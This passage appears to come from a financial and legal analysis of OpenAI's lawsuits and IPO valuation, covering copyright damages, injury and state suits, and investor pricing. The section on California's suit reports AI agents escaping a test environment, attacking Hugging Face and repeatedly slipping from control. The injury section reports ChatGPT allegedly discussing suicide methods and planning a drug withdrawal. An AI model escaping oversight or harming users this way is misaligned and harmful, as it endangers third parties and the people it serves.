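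The US government also backs fair use, telling the court that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The judge does not have to follow this advice, but it adds weight to OpenAI's position. OpenAI published extracts from 20 supportive filings in October but left out any filed for the publishers.

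A split decision is possible. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to submit a brief supporting neither side. It considers the training probably lawful, but doesn't think the same of ChatGPT fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers. If Stein agreed, OpenAI could keep its models but might have to redesign its search features or pay for the pages they use. Those payments would recur every year, unlike damages for past training.

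The Times has also asked for the destruction of models that contain its work. Such an order could be worse for OpenAI than a fine, since the company would have to train replacements and might have nothing comparable to sell in the meantime. A court is unlikely to grant it, because judges weigh the hardship an injunction would cause, and publishers that sell licences to AI companies will find it hard to argue that money cannot compensate them. OpenAI's 2024 licence with News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth about $250 million over five years.

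### The damages arithmetic

US copyright law lets an owner claim statutory damages without proving how much money the copying cost them. These damages usually range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but the maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, meaning that the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility.

10.8 million works would cost OpenAI $8.1 billion at the minimum and $1.62 trillion at the maximum, which is almost twice its March valuation. A court is unlikely to award the maximum, but even the minimum equals 11 per cent of the $73 billion in cash and securities that OpenAI held at the end of March.

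The number of works matters as much as the rate. To claim statutory damages, an owner generally must have registered a work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. The law also allows only one award per compilation. The federal appeals court in New York has treated the songs on an album as one work when the owner issued them together, but has allowed separate awards for songs that the owner also issued individually. Newspapers can argue that each online article is a separate work. If a court instead treated every 200 articles as one edition, 10.8 million works would count as 54,000.

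The authors' claims involve fewer works. In a 2023 complaint, a group of authors estimated that one of OpenAI's training datasets contained about 294,000 books. The table applies four rates to these three counts.

| Award per work | 10.8 million articles | 54,000 editions | 294,000 books |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | $8.1 billion | $41 million | $221 million |
| $3,000 (Anthropic's settlement) | $32.4 billion | $162 million | $882 million |
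| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $324 billion | $1.6 billion | $8.8 billion |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $1.62 trillion | $8.1 billion | $44.1 billion |

The $3,000 rate comes from the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers for about half a million books. That rate is four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. The settlement covered roughly one in fourteen of the more than seven million copies Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. Most of the copies were duplicates or did not qualify for the class, for instance because nobody had registered the copyright in time.

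The case against Anthropic depended on how it obtained the books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, and that Anthropic could buy and scan printed books for that purpose, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic settled before a trial over the pirated copies, where the maximum damages allowed by law would have exceeded $70 billion.

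The authors suing OpenAI similarly allege that it downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate site. OpenAI deleted two book datasets in 2022, and the authors want to show that it did so because it knew the copies were unlawful. Such evidence would help them prove wilful infringement, which would raise the maximum statutory damages fivefold. It could also allow their claim to continue if Stein followed Alsup and found the training itself lawful.

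Newspapers publish their articles on the open web or behind paywalls, so the Anthropic settlement is a weaker guide to their case. If Stein finds that copying articles for training was fair use, their largest claim will probably fail, leaving disputes over ChatGPT's answers. If he does not, OpenAI would owe $32.4 billion at the $3,000 rate, but only if each article counts separately and OpenAI settles on the same terms as Anthropic. The News Corp licence suggests a cheaper settlement. Ten agreements of that size would cost $2.5 billion over five years and would also let OpenAI use new articles.

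The authors' piracy claim is therefore more likely to lead to a payment, but the publishers' claim could lead to a much larger one. OpenAI would probably class both as reasonably possible losses, unless settlement talks had advanced enough to make one probable.

OpenAI won an appeal in September, when the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking code from GitHub, a site where developers share software (Law360, *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*). The court held that the programmers had not given proper notice that they wanted to argue about the material going into the AI. The ruling leaves the fair-use question open for other plaintiffs.

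### Copyright rulings abroad

Fair use is an American defence, so a victory in New York would not protect OpenAI abroad. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case about the lyrics of nine songs. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that a memorised text counted as a copy, and that Germany's exception for data mining did not permit such copying. The court ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and held it liable for damages.

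The English High Court had taken nearly the opposite view a week earlier. In a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images against the image company Stability AI, the judge ruled that a model that did not store the pictures was not itself an infringing copy. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

The German and English rulings were both first-instance decisions. The damages for nine songs would be trivial for OpenAI, but the German court's reasoning could apply to any text that a user can get a model to repeat. OpenAI might then have to filter its answers in Germany, buy licences or train models that memorise less. The English ruling is less reassuring for OpenAI than it appears, because a court might decide differently about a model that does reproduce long passages.

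### Suicide and other personal injury claims

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In the suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim that ChatGPT is a defective product and that the company was negligent in designing and releasing it.

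Suits against social networks often fail because US law generally protects an online service from liability for what its users write. The theory avoids this difficulty because ChatGPT writes its own answers. OpenAI can still argue that the answers are speech and that the chatbot did not cause the death. In its reply to the Raines, the company said that Adam had evaded safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

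Courts have not yet resolved which of these positions is right. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed with product-liability claims about the design of another chatbot, Character.AI. The companies in that case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided those claims.

OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that one organisation, Tech Justice Law, had filed a dozen with other lawyers before it added four more in October. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

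The claims have also spread beyond emotional dependence on a chatbot. In October the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, accused ChatGPT of drawing up a plan for her to stop taking the drug that controlled her seizures. They allege that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that the plan cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero, and that no court has yet tested whether this contributed to her death.

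California has grouped many of the cases under one judge in proceeding 5431, and Tech Justice Law expects its latest suits to join them. The judge can settle common legal questions once, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. Lawyers in large groups of cases often take a few to trial first and use the verdicts to value the rest. The first verdicts could therefore affect OpenAI's total liability by far more than the damages they award.

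Fifty suits at $20 million each would cost $1 billion, which OpenAI could afford. The number of future claims is the greater uncertainty. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 905 million weekly users of early 2026, that rate would mean more than 1.3 million people a week. Very few would have grounds to sue, and many may have had suicidal thoughts before they opened ChatGPT. But if one in a thousand of a single week's group sued and won $5 million each, OpenAI would owe about $6.8 billion.

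The plaintiffs also want changes to the product. The Raines asked for age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI has already introduced parental controls, and in August 2026 it launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. A court order would now cost OpenAI less, because it has voluntarily begun to do what a judge might require. The changes could also reduce the number of new claims, but they do not remove liability for earlier deaths.

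### The states' consumer protection suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over similar harms, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. British Columbia, in Canada, had sued in September. A proposed class action over children's data reached a federal court in California on 13 October.

The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, Bernard and Hendrix write. This may be easier to prove than a personal injury claim, because a consumer protection case can focus on whether the company misled the public. A family that sues over a death has to show that ChatGPT caused it. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

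OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. It said it wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

The states want penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, the deletion of user data and restrictions on testing advanced models, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. At the maximum rate, a thousand violations would cost $50 million, but the penalty would be $50 billion if each of a million users counted as a separate violation.

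Meta's case is a more realistic comparison. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* reports that states using the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta, which 42 attorneys general had sued in 2023. Split equally among 42 states, that is about $22 million each, so nine states would receive about $200 million from OpenAI on the same terms. The comparison is rough because states differ in size and the allegations against OpenAI include deaths and violent attacks. More states could also join. Even a payment as large as Meta's would be only 1.3 per cent of OpenAI's March cash and securities.

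An order to delete data could cost OpenAI more than the penalty if the company had trained its models on that data. Deleting stored conversations is cheap, but removing their influence from a trained model is difficult and might require retraining it.

### California's suit over AI agents

The most serious government case arose from a cyberattack in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

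Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. A year earlier, Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) had described him as "encouraged" by Altman's response to concerns about children's safety.

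California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could attack computer networks, removed their safeguards for testing and then failed to monitor them. The state says OpenAI missed signs of the escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of withholding the full list of incidents and answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

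The suit relies partly on California's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Eighty incidents would cost at most $200,000. If a court instead counted a violation for each of ten million Californians who relied on misleading safety claims, the maximum would be $25 billion. Judges have wide discretion and would be unlikely to impose a penalty that large.

California also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and wants the court to order OpenAI to abate it. In an earlier nuisance case over lead paint, a California court ordered three manufacturers to pay $1.15 billion for inspections and repairs. After an appeal reduced the amount, they settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI's costs might include stronger test environments, outside monitoring or compensation for those who had to secure their systems.

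An injunction on testing would affect OpenAI's core business, because the company's growth depends on frequent new models. July's release raised annualised revenue by about a fifth. At the September run-rate of $50 billion, an order that delayed a similar release by three months would cost OpenAI about $2.5 billion in revenue. It could lose more if customers moved to a competitor not under such an order. But an order that only required better containment might cost little and prevent another attack.

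The accusation about missing information matters to the IPO because, if OpenAI knew of other serious incidents and left them out of its prospectus, investors might sue over the omission as well as the harm. OpenAI has to decide what to disclose while defending itself in court, and detailed descriptions in a prospectus could help California prove its case.

### The subscribers' antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development, and that customers therefore paid for worse chatbots than they would otherwise have had.

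US antitrust law triples any damages, and a court can make one defendant pay the whole amount. If 20 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for a year, the damages would be $480 million before tripling and $1.44 billion after. But the plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public may simply share an opinion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a limited antitrust waiver for safety talks, which shows an interest in cooperation but also suggests that he did not think the companies were already free to coordinate. All four companies have also kept releasing new models, which makes the claim harder to prove.

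### The cases by size, likelihood and timing

OpenAI has not published how it classifies these cases. The likelihoods and most of the dates below are estimates based on the evidence and the stage of each case in early December 2026. "Material" means large enough to affect an investor's decision, whether through a payment or a court order.

| Case | Possible payment | Possible order | Likelihood of a material loss | Next decision |
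|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | Up to $150 billion | Unwind the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman | Low | Any appeal ruling probably in 2027 or 2028 |
| xAI trade secrets | No reliable estimate | Limits on using xAI's information | Low | Appeal ruling probably in 2027 |
| News publishers' copyright | $41 million to $32.4 billion at the lower two rates | Change search answers, or at worst destroy models | Reasonably possible | Fair-use ruling pending |
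| Authors' copyright | $221 million to $882 million for 294,000 books at the lower two rates | Delete pirated copies | Reasonably possible, with a settlement the likeliest form | Fair-use ruling pending |
| Personal injury | About $1 billion for 50 cases at $20 million each, more if claims multiply | Age checks and other safeguards | Reasonably possible | First trials could set the value of later cases |
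| Florida and eight other states | About $200 million at Meta's rate | Delete data, limit testing | Reasonably possible | Early rulings probably in 2027 |
| California over AI agents | No reliable estimate | Restrict or supervise testing | Reasonably possible, mainly through an order | Early rulings probably in 2027 |
| Subscribers' antitrust suit | $1.44 billion in the example above | Ban on coordinating a slowdown | Low | Ruling on dismissal probably in 2027 |

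## How investors were expected to price the risks, and how they did

Investors have to account for OpenAI's losses, computing contracts and lawsuits in a single price. A risk can lower that price in several ways, and some matter far more than others for a company whose profits are years away.

### How a risk lowers the price

The simplest effect of these risks is to lower expected profit. Investors can treat unused computing capacity as they would a lawsuit, by multiplying the possible cost by its probability. A 30 per cent chance of paying $10 billion a year for unused capacity lowers expected pre-tax profit by $3 billion a year.

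Investors also want a higher return from riskier shares. A holding that will probably be worth $100 in four years is worth $68 today to someone who wants 10 per cent a year, but only $48 to someone who wants 20 per cent. Large investors can reduce their exposure to a lost lawsuit by owning shares in many companies, so they mainly want a higher return for risks that would hit when their other shares were falling too. OpenAI's computing contracts carry that kind of risk, because the payments are largely fixed and demand for AI would probably weaken in a market slump.

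Later share sales can also reduce the value of existing shares. Suppose an investor owns 1 per cent of a company worth $1 trillion, and the company raises $100 billion by selling new shares. If it sells them at the full price, the investor owns a smaller percentage of a richer company, and the stake is still worth $10 billion. If it has to sell them at half that price, the stake falls to about $9.2 billion. A bad market can therefore hurt shareholders in a company that must keep raising money, even if its business is sound.

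Finally, buyers pay less for a company when they cannot check what it is worth. Suppose OpenAI is worth either $800 billion or $1.2 trillion, depending on costs that only its managers can see. The average is $1 trillion, but the managers would be much more eager to sell at that price if the true value were $800 billion, so a careful buyer offers less. Audited accounts in a prospectus would shrink this discount, unless they showed that costs were as high as buyers had feared.

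### A valuation from the 2030 revenue target

OpenAI told potential investors in 2026 that its annual revenue could reach $280 billion by 2030, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Preps 2026 IPO, Reportedly Eyes $1 Trillion Valuation*. That is about what Microsoft took in during the year to June 2025. The target is enough for a rough valuation at the end of 2026, with some assumptions:

1. OpenAI keeps 25 per cent of its 2030 revenue as profit after tax, which is $70 billion.
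2. Investors at the end of 2030 pay 25 times annual profit, making the company worth $1.75 trillion.
3. Investors today want 15 per cent a year for four years. Dividing by 1.15 four times gives about $1 trillion.
4. OpenAI still has to raise $150 billion, in today's money, to get there. Subtracting it leaves $850 billion for the existing shares.

The $150 billion is a guess based on OpenAI's September forecast that it would use $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI began 2026 with $40 billion. Investors promised $122 billion in March and paid in another $11 billion in November, so it still needs $105 billion. The other $45 billion is a cushion in case revenue falls short of the $350 billion the forecast assumed for 2030.

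The result almost exactly matches the March valuation of $852 billion, but that is a coincidence, as other reasonable assumptions give very different results. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (starting value) | Worse case | OpenAI's value | Better case | OpenAI's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit margin (25%) | 10% | $250 billion | 35% | $1,250 billion |
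| 2030 revenue ($280 billion) | $213 billion | $610 billion | $350 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Multiple of profit (25) | 20 | $650 billion | 30 | $1,050 billion |
| Required return (15%) | 20% | $690 billion | 10% | $1,050 billion |
| Capital still to raise ($150 billion) | $300 billion | $700 billion | $50 billion | $950 billion |

The margin is the largest source of uncertainty in the valuation. A 10 per cent change in revenue, the multiple or the margin would have the same effect, but investors know much less about the margin. OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft kept about 36 cents of each dollar as profit in the year mentioned above. A business that has to match its rivals' prices and keep training new models might settle at a 10 per cent margin or never make a profit.

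Each percentage point of margin adds $40 billion to OpenAI's value. If OpenAI had to pay $28 billion a year for computing that brought in no revenue, its margin would fall by up to 10 points and its value by up to $400 billion. A one-time payment of $32.4 billion to news publishers, at Anthropic's settlement rate, would cost less than the value of one point of margin. Lawsuits affect the price more if they permanently raise OpenAI's costs or slow its releases.

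In this calculation, losses before 2030 matter only because OpenAI must raise capital to cover them. Doubling that capital lowers the value by 18 per cent, a serious drop but far smaller than if OpenAI never earns a good margin. The calculation also assumes that new investors pay a fair price. If OpenAI has to raise the money in a slump, existing shareholders will lose more.

### Forecasts from January to April

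In January, Nolan treated the listing as a test of investors' patience. If OpenAI could list while burning billions and projecting losses until 2030, the AI boom could continue. An offering that went badly, or a cut in its price, would mean that investors would no longer tolerate "hype over fundamentals".

Earlier demand for OpenAI's shares supported the optimists. When OpenAI raised $8.3 billion at a $300 billion valuation in August 2025, investors asked for five times as many shares as were available, Fortune (2025) reported, citing the New York Times. Some early backers were frustrated, reportedly because they got fewer shares than they wanted. Investors who stayed out because of the losses would have missed the rise in valuation to $500 billion that autumn.

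Friar made the same argument after the March round. She said the round was the largest in history, had attracted more money than OpenAI wanted to accept and showed "strong conviction" in the company's direction, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026), reprinted from the Financial Times. She also argued that the money gave OpenAI flexibility. A company with plenty of cash can wait for a good market before listing, so it is less likely to have to sell shares cheaply.

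Sceptics could cite HSBC's estimate that OpenAI would face a $207 billion shortfall by 2030, on revenue of $213 billion. In September OpenAI itself had forecast a shortfall of $278 billion, a third higher, even though it assumed much more revenue. HSBC was therefore right that OpenAI would need an extraordinary amount of money, and if anything its estimate was too low. But the estimate did not measure investors' willingness to supply that money. Their promises in the March round alone equalled 59 per cent of the shortfall HSBC had estimated.

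Other critics worried more about competition than about the accounts. Jai Das, president of the investment firm Sapphire Ventures, called OpenAI "the Netscape of AI", after the early web browser company that Microsoft overtook. Das had invested in neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. An early backer of OpenAI asked why a company with a billion ChatGPT users was turning to coding and corporate sales, and called it "deeply unfocused". Olson wrote in April that Altman needed "a big win" because ChatGPT was losing consumers to Google's Gemini while Anthropic squeezed its corporate business. These critics doubted the eventual margin, which affects the valuation above the most.

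An investor who had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic objected to the $852 billion valuation, telling the Financial Times that buying at that price meant assuming an IPO valuation of at least $1.2 trillion. That would be a gain of 41 per cent, or 29 per cent if the $1.2 trillion included $100 billion of new money from the IPO. Such a gain is not outlandish for a risky holding that an investor may be unable to sell for a year or more.

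Anthropic looked cheaper at the time. Its latest valuation was $380 billion, about 13 times its annualised revenue of $30 billion at the end of March, while OpenAI's was 34 times the $25 billion it had reached in February. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's accounting inflated its revenue by roughly $8 billion, but even without that sum Anthropic's multiple would be only 17. The gap was partly due to Anthropic's valuation being older than its revenue figure, and investors would have paid more in a new round. Still, it gave them a reason to question OpenAI's price.

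### The prices OpenAI got and the prices it did not

| Date | Valuation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $500 billion | Price used for staff shares |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | Investors promised $122 billion |
| June | $1 trillion | Altman's reported minimum for a listing |
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion | Investors' offer, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion |
| September to October | $1.4 trillion or more | OpenAI sought at least $30 billion, but demand fell short |
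| Late October onwards | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI sought up to $20 billion and had about $11 billion by 6 November |

*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) gives the June figure, and *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports the September offer.

OpenAI lowered the valuation for its autumn round before it reduced the amount it sought. Around 24 October, it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion but still hoped to raise up to $30 billion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue leading the round. People involved called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*).

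The Financial Times first reported the second cut on Friday 30 October, citing people with knowledge of the matter. Dina (2026) writes in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that this was OpenAI's deadline for investors to commit, and that some had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that CNBC confirmed the smaller target the next day, and describes the $1.25 trillion valuation as post-money.

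Bloomberg reported on 6 November that OpenAI had received about $11 billion and might receive up to $9 billion more within weeks (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On 12 November CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The Financial Times gave a figure of $11 billion on 1 December. CNBC may have included money promised but not yet received, but none of the reports explains the difference.

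By December OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one financial adviser told the Financial Times that not a single wealthy client wanted to take part and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors complained about how fast OpenAI was spending cash and how little they could see of its finances.

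Even so, the valuation of $1.25 trillion, including $20 billion of new money, gave the March investors a paper gain of up to 44 per cent, before allowing for shares issued to staff in between. It was also slightly above the $1.2 trillion that investors had reportedly offered in September, so OpenAI had come down to roughly what buyers had been willing to pay all along. More worryingly, it then struggled to raise $20 billion at that price, although investors had promised it $122 billion in March.

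The accounts alone probably did not frighten investors. The audited figures for 2025 leaked in June, and three months later investors offered 41 per cent more than the March price. AI shares fell after the $20 billion correction to OpenAI's annualised revenue on 8 October, and by 30 October the Nasdaq was 7.8 per cent below its record of 6 October. Anthropic's listing in November, at a lower price than it had hoped for, added to the pressure.

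It is hard to separate these causes. OpenAI's asking price fell by about 11 per cent, not much more than the Nasdaq, and shares in fast-growing companies usually fall by more than the market. This suggests that the sell-off was the main reason for the lower price. The sell-off is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's trouble finding buyers afterwards, because another price cut could have attracted more of them. OpenAI's refusal to make one suggests that it valued the $1.25 trillion figure more than the missing money. It expected to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, so $9 billion would last less than three months.

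Flat revenue then gave the remaining buyers another reason to hesitate. At the end of November, annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, nearly 20 per cent below OpenAI's internal outlook for the fourth quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Faisal (2026), *SoftBank's Credit Risk Hits Its Highest Since 2009 as OpenAI Growth Stalls*. If December was no better, OpenAI would miss its 2026 revenue forecast by about 3 per cent. Two flat months matter much more to OpenAI than they would to a mature company, because a valuation of $1.25 trillion depends on revenue growing almost eightfold in four years.

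Under the worked example's assumptions, OpenAI would need a profit margin of 35 per cent in 2030, close to Microsoft's, to justify a price of $1.25 trillion, and 39 per cent to justify the original $1.4 trillion. If OpenAI meets its September forecast of $350 billion in revenue, a margin of 28 per cent would justify the lower price. The autumn investors were therefore still very optimistic. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) quotes the Financial Times' view that it was too soon to say OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry.

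### SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave

Investors who doubted OpenAI could not sell its shares on an exchange, but they could sell the shares and bonds of companies that depended on it. SoftBank, the most exposed, had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI, including $10 billion in October, for a stake of about 13 per cent. It would therefore lose money on its investment if OpenAI's valuation fell below roughly $500 billion.

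SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13 per cent in June after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might delay its IPO to 2027. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs slipped too, because banks earn large fees from listings. By early December, SoftBank's shares were about 60 per cent below their June high, according to 凤凰网's *软银信用风险创2009年以来新高，压垮它的是OpenAI* (2026).

The prices of credit default swaps are a clearer measure of the risk to lenders. These contracts insure bondholders against default, and traders quote their annual price in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of the insured debt. Five-year insurance on SoftBank's debt cost 432 basis points on 20 October, passed 500 on 25 November and reached about 585 on 5 December, the highest since August 2009. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt cost about $585,000 a year.

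If bondholders recovered 40 per cent of their money after a default, a price of 585 basis points would imply about a 10 per cent chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for bearing the risk. The rise in the price since October is more informative than its level.

SoftBank's own borrowing became more expensive. In October *孙正义的保险丝快断了* (袁, 2026) reported that a recent batch of its bonds paid up to 9.75 per cent. Borrowing $10 billion at that rate costs $975 million a year in interest, while SoftBank's OpenAI shares bring in no cash until it can sell some. On 4 December a bond that SoftBank had sold to Japanese savers in September yielded about 2.36 percentage points more than comparable government debt, the widest gap since it was issued.

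Several analysts criticised SoftBank for concentrating its money in so few companies. David Gibson of MST Financial said it had gone from betting on many numbers at roulette to betting only on red or black. James Athey, a bond manager at the British firm Marlborough, found the strategy too aggressive and said SoftBank would not be his first choice even among high-yield bonds. Another analyst, Amir Anvarzadeh, advised investors to bet on a fall in its shares.

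At the end of June, SoftBank's debt was 13 per cent of the value of its holdings, below its own ceiling of 25 per cent. With the same debt, the holdings would have had to lose almost half their value to breach the ceiling. Besides OpenAI, another cause of concern was that SoftBank was considering buying an American security company worth tens of billions of dollars. The chief executive of Fujiwara Capital, an investment firm, blamed OpenAI's slower revenue growth, its delayed listing and the possibility that Democrats would obstruct data centres after the US midterm elections.

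Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave also fell on the October revenue report, Oracle's by more than 5 per cent and CoreWeave's by nearly 8 per cent, while the Nasdaq 100 index lost 1.4 per cent. OpenAI accounts for up to half of Oracle's backlog but at most about a fifth of CoreWeave's, so dependence on OpenAI does not explain why CoreWeave fell further. Traders may have worried more about CoreWeave's ability to borrow. By October, insuring its debt cost more than 1,100 basis points, nearly twice what it cost to insure SoftBank's in December.

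Demand for such insurance also grew across the industry. 袁 reports that average weekly trading in default swaps on AI-related companies, including Oracle and Nvidia, rose from less than $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. Most of that increase came before OpenAI cut its funding round. The higher volume shows that more people wanted to buy or sell protection, but it doesn't measure how likely they thought a default was.

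These costs can hurt OpenAI even if it has little debt of its own, because it relies on other companies to borrow for it. If SoftBank has to pay more to borrow, it has less to invest in OpenAI's next round. If Oracle has to pay more to finance data centres, it has a reason to ask for higher fees in future contracts.

### What private prices cannot show

A few buyers set the price of a private company. More than 25 investors took part in OpenAI's March round, while millions can trade a listed company's shares. Investors who think a private company is overpriced usually stay out, and they have no simple way to bet against it, so the valuation reflects the views of the keenest buyers. Part of the pessimism about OpenAI appeared instead in SoftBank's share price, where it was hard to separate from concerns about SoftBank's own debts.

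Marketplaces that trade stand-ins for private shares gave some sign of wider opinion. The Irish Times' article reported that demand there in April was already stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. These markets are small and their prices are unreliable, but the preference appeared six months before OpenAI's round ran into trouble. OpenAI also planned to offer shares to wealthy individuals and ordinary investors at the same $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Dina and to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*. Sales at a fixed price can show how many people accept that price, but not what the others would have paid.

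The investors may also get more than shares. The autumn deal was to give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the Gulf, where its largest new backers, including the Emirati state fund MGX, are based. An investor that hopes to sell such capacity may accept a higher share price than one that only wants a return on the shares. In 2025 the venture capital firm Thrive Capital had the right to invest at the previous round's valuation but paid the same price as the other investors (Muppidi, in *OpenAI's User Targets; General Catalyst's Bigger Seed Bet*).

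Private investors often have a right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company. With that right, an investor who paid in at $1.25 trillion would lose nothing if OpenAI were sold for $500 billion, while an ordinary shareholder who paid the same price would lose 60 per cent. Such rights normally end at an IPO, when the protected shares turn into ordinary ones. A member of the public who pays the last private price may therefore be buying a less valuable share than the private investors bought at that price.

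The March price is especially hard to interpret because two of OpenAI's suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia, promised up to $80 billion of the $122 billion, leaving $42 billion from everyone else. The more relevant comparison with the autumn may therefore be between $42 billion and $11 billion, which is still a steep drop but a much smaller one than the headline totals suggest.

A private valuation can also stay unchanged for months. SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion on 30 September. Adding its $10 billion October investment and dividing by its 13 per cent stake gives about $843 billion for the whole company, so SoftBank was apparently still using the March price. By then investors had reportedly offered $1.2 trillion. If they had offered less than the March price, SoftBank might have been just as slow to write down its stake.

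## What the SpaceX and Anthropic listings showed

While OpenAI waited, two other companies with large AI businesses went public. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026 and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. Both had to publish the kind of accounts OpenAI was still keeping confidential, and far more people could buy their shares than could invest in a private round.

### SpaceX's AI losses

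SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Its AI segment combines xAI's models with the social network X, and in its *S-1* (2026) SpaceX described a plan to launch AI computing satellites on its own rockets. The other two segments are Starlink, which sells satellite internet, and the launch business. Tunguz gives these figures for 2025:

| Segment | Revenue | Operating margin | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
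| Starlink | $11.4 billion | 39% | $4.2 billion |
| Space | $4.1 billion | -16% | $3.8 billion |
| AI | $3.2 billion | -199% | $12.7 billion |

SpaceX's AI segment brought in 17 per cent of revenue and took 61 per cent of capital spending. Its operating loss of $6.4 billion exceeded Starlink's profit of $4.4 billion. SpaceX as a whole lost about $2.6 billion, or 14 cents per dollar of revenue, but would have made an operating profit of about $3.7 billion without AI.

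SpaceX's AI losses were growing when it published its prospectus in May. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI segment had revenue of $818 million, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), and lost $2.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That is about $3 lost per dollar of revenue, nearly twice OpenAI's $1.63 in the same quarter. SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in those three months, and at that rate two more quarters would have used up the rest. It also had $29.1 billion of debt.

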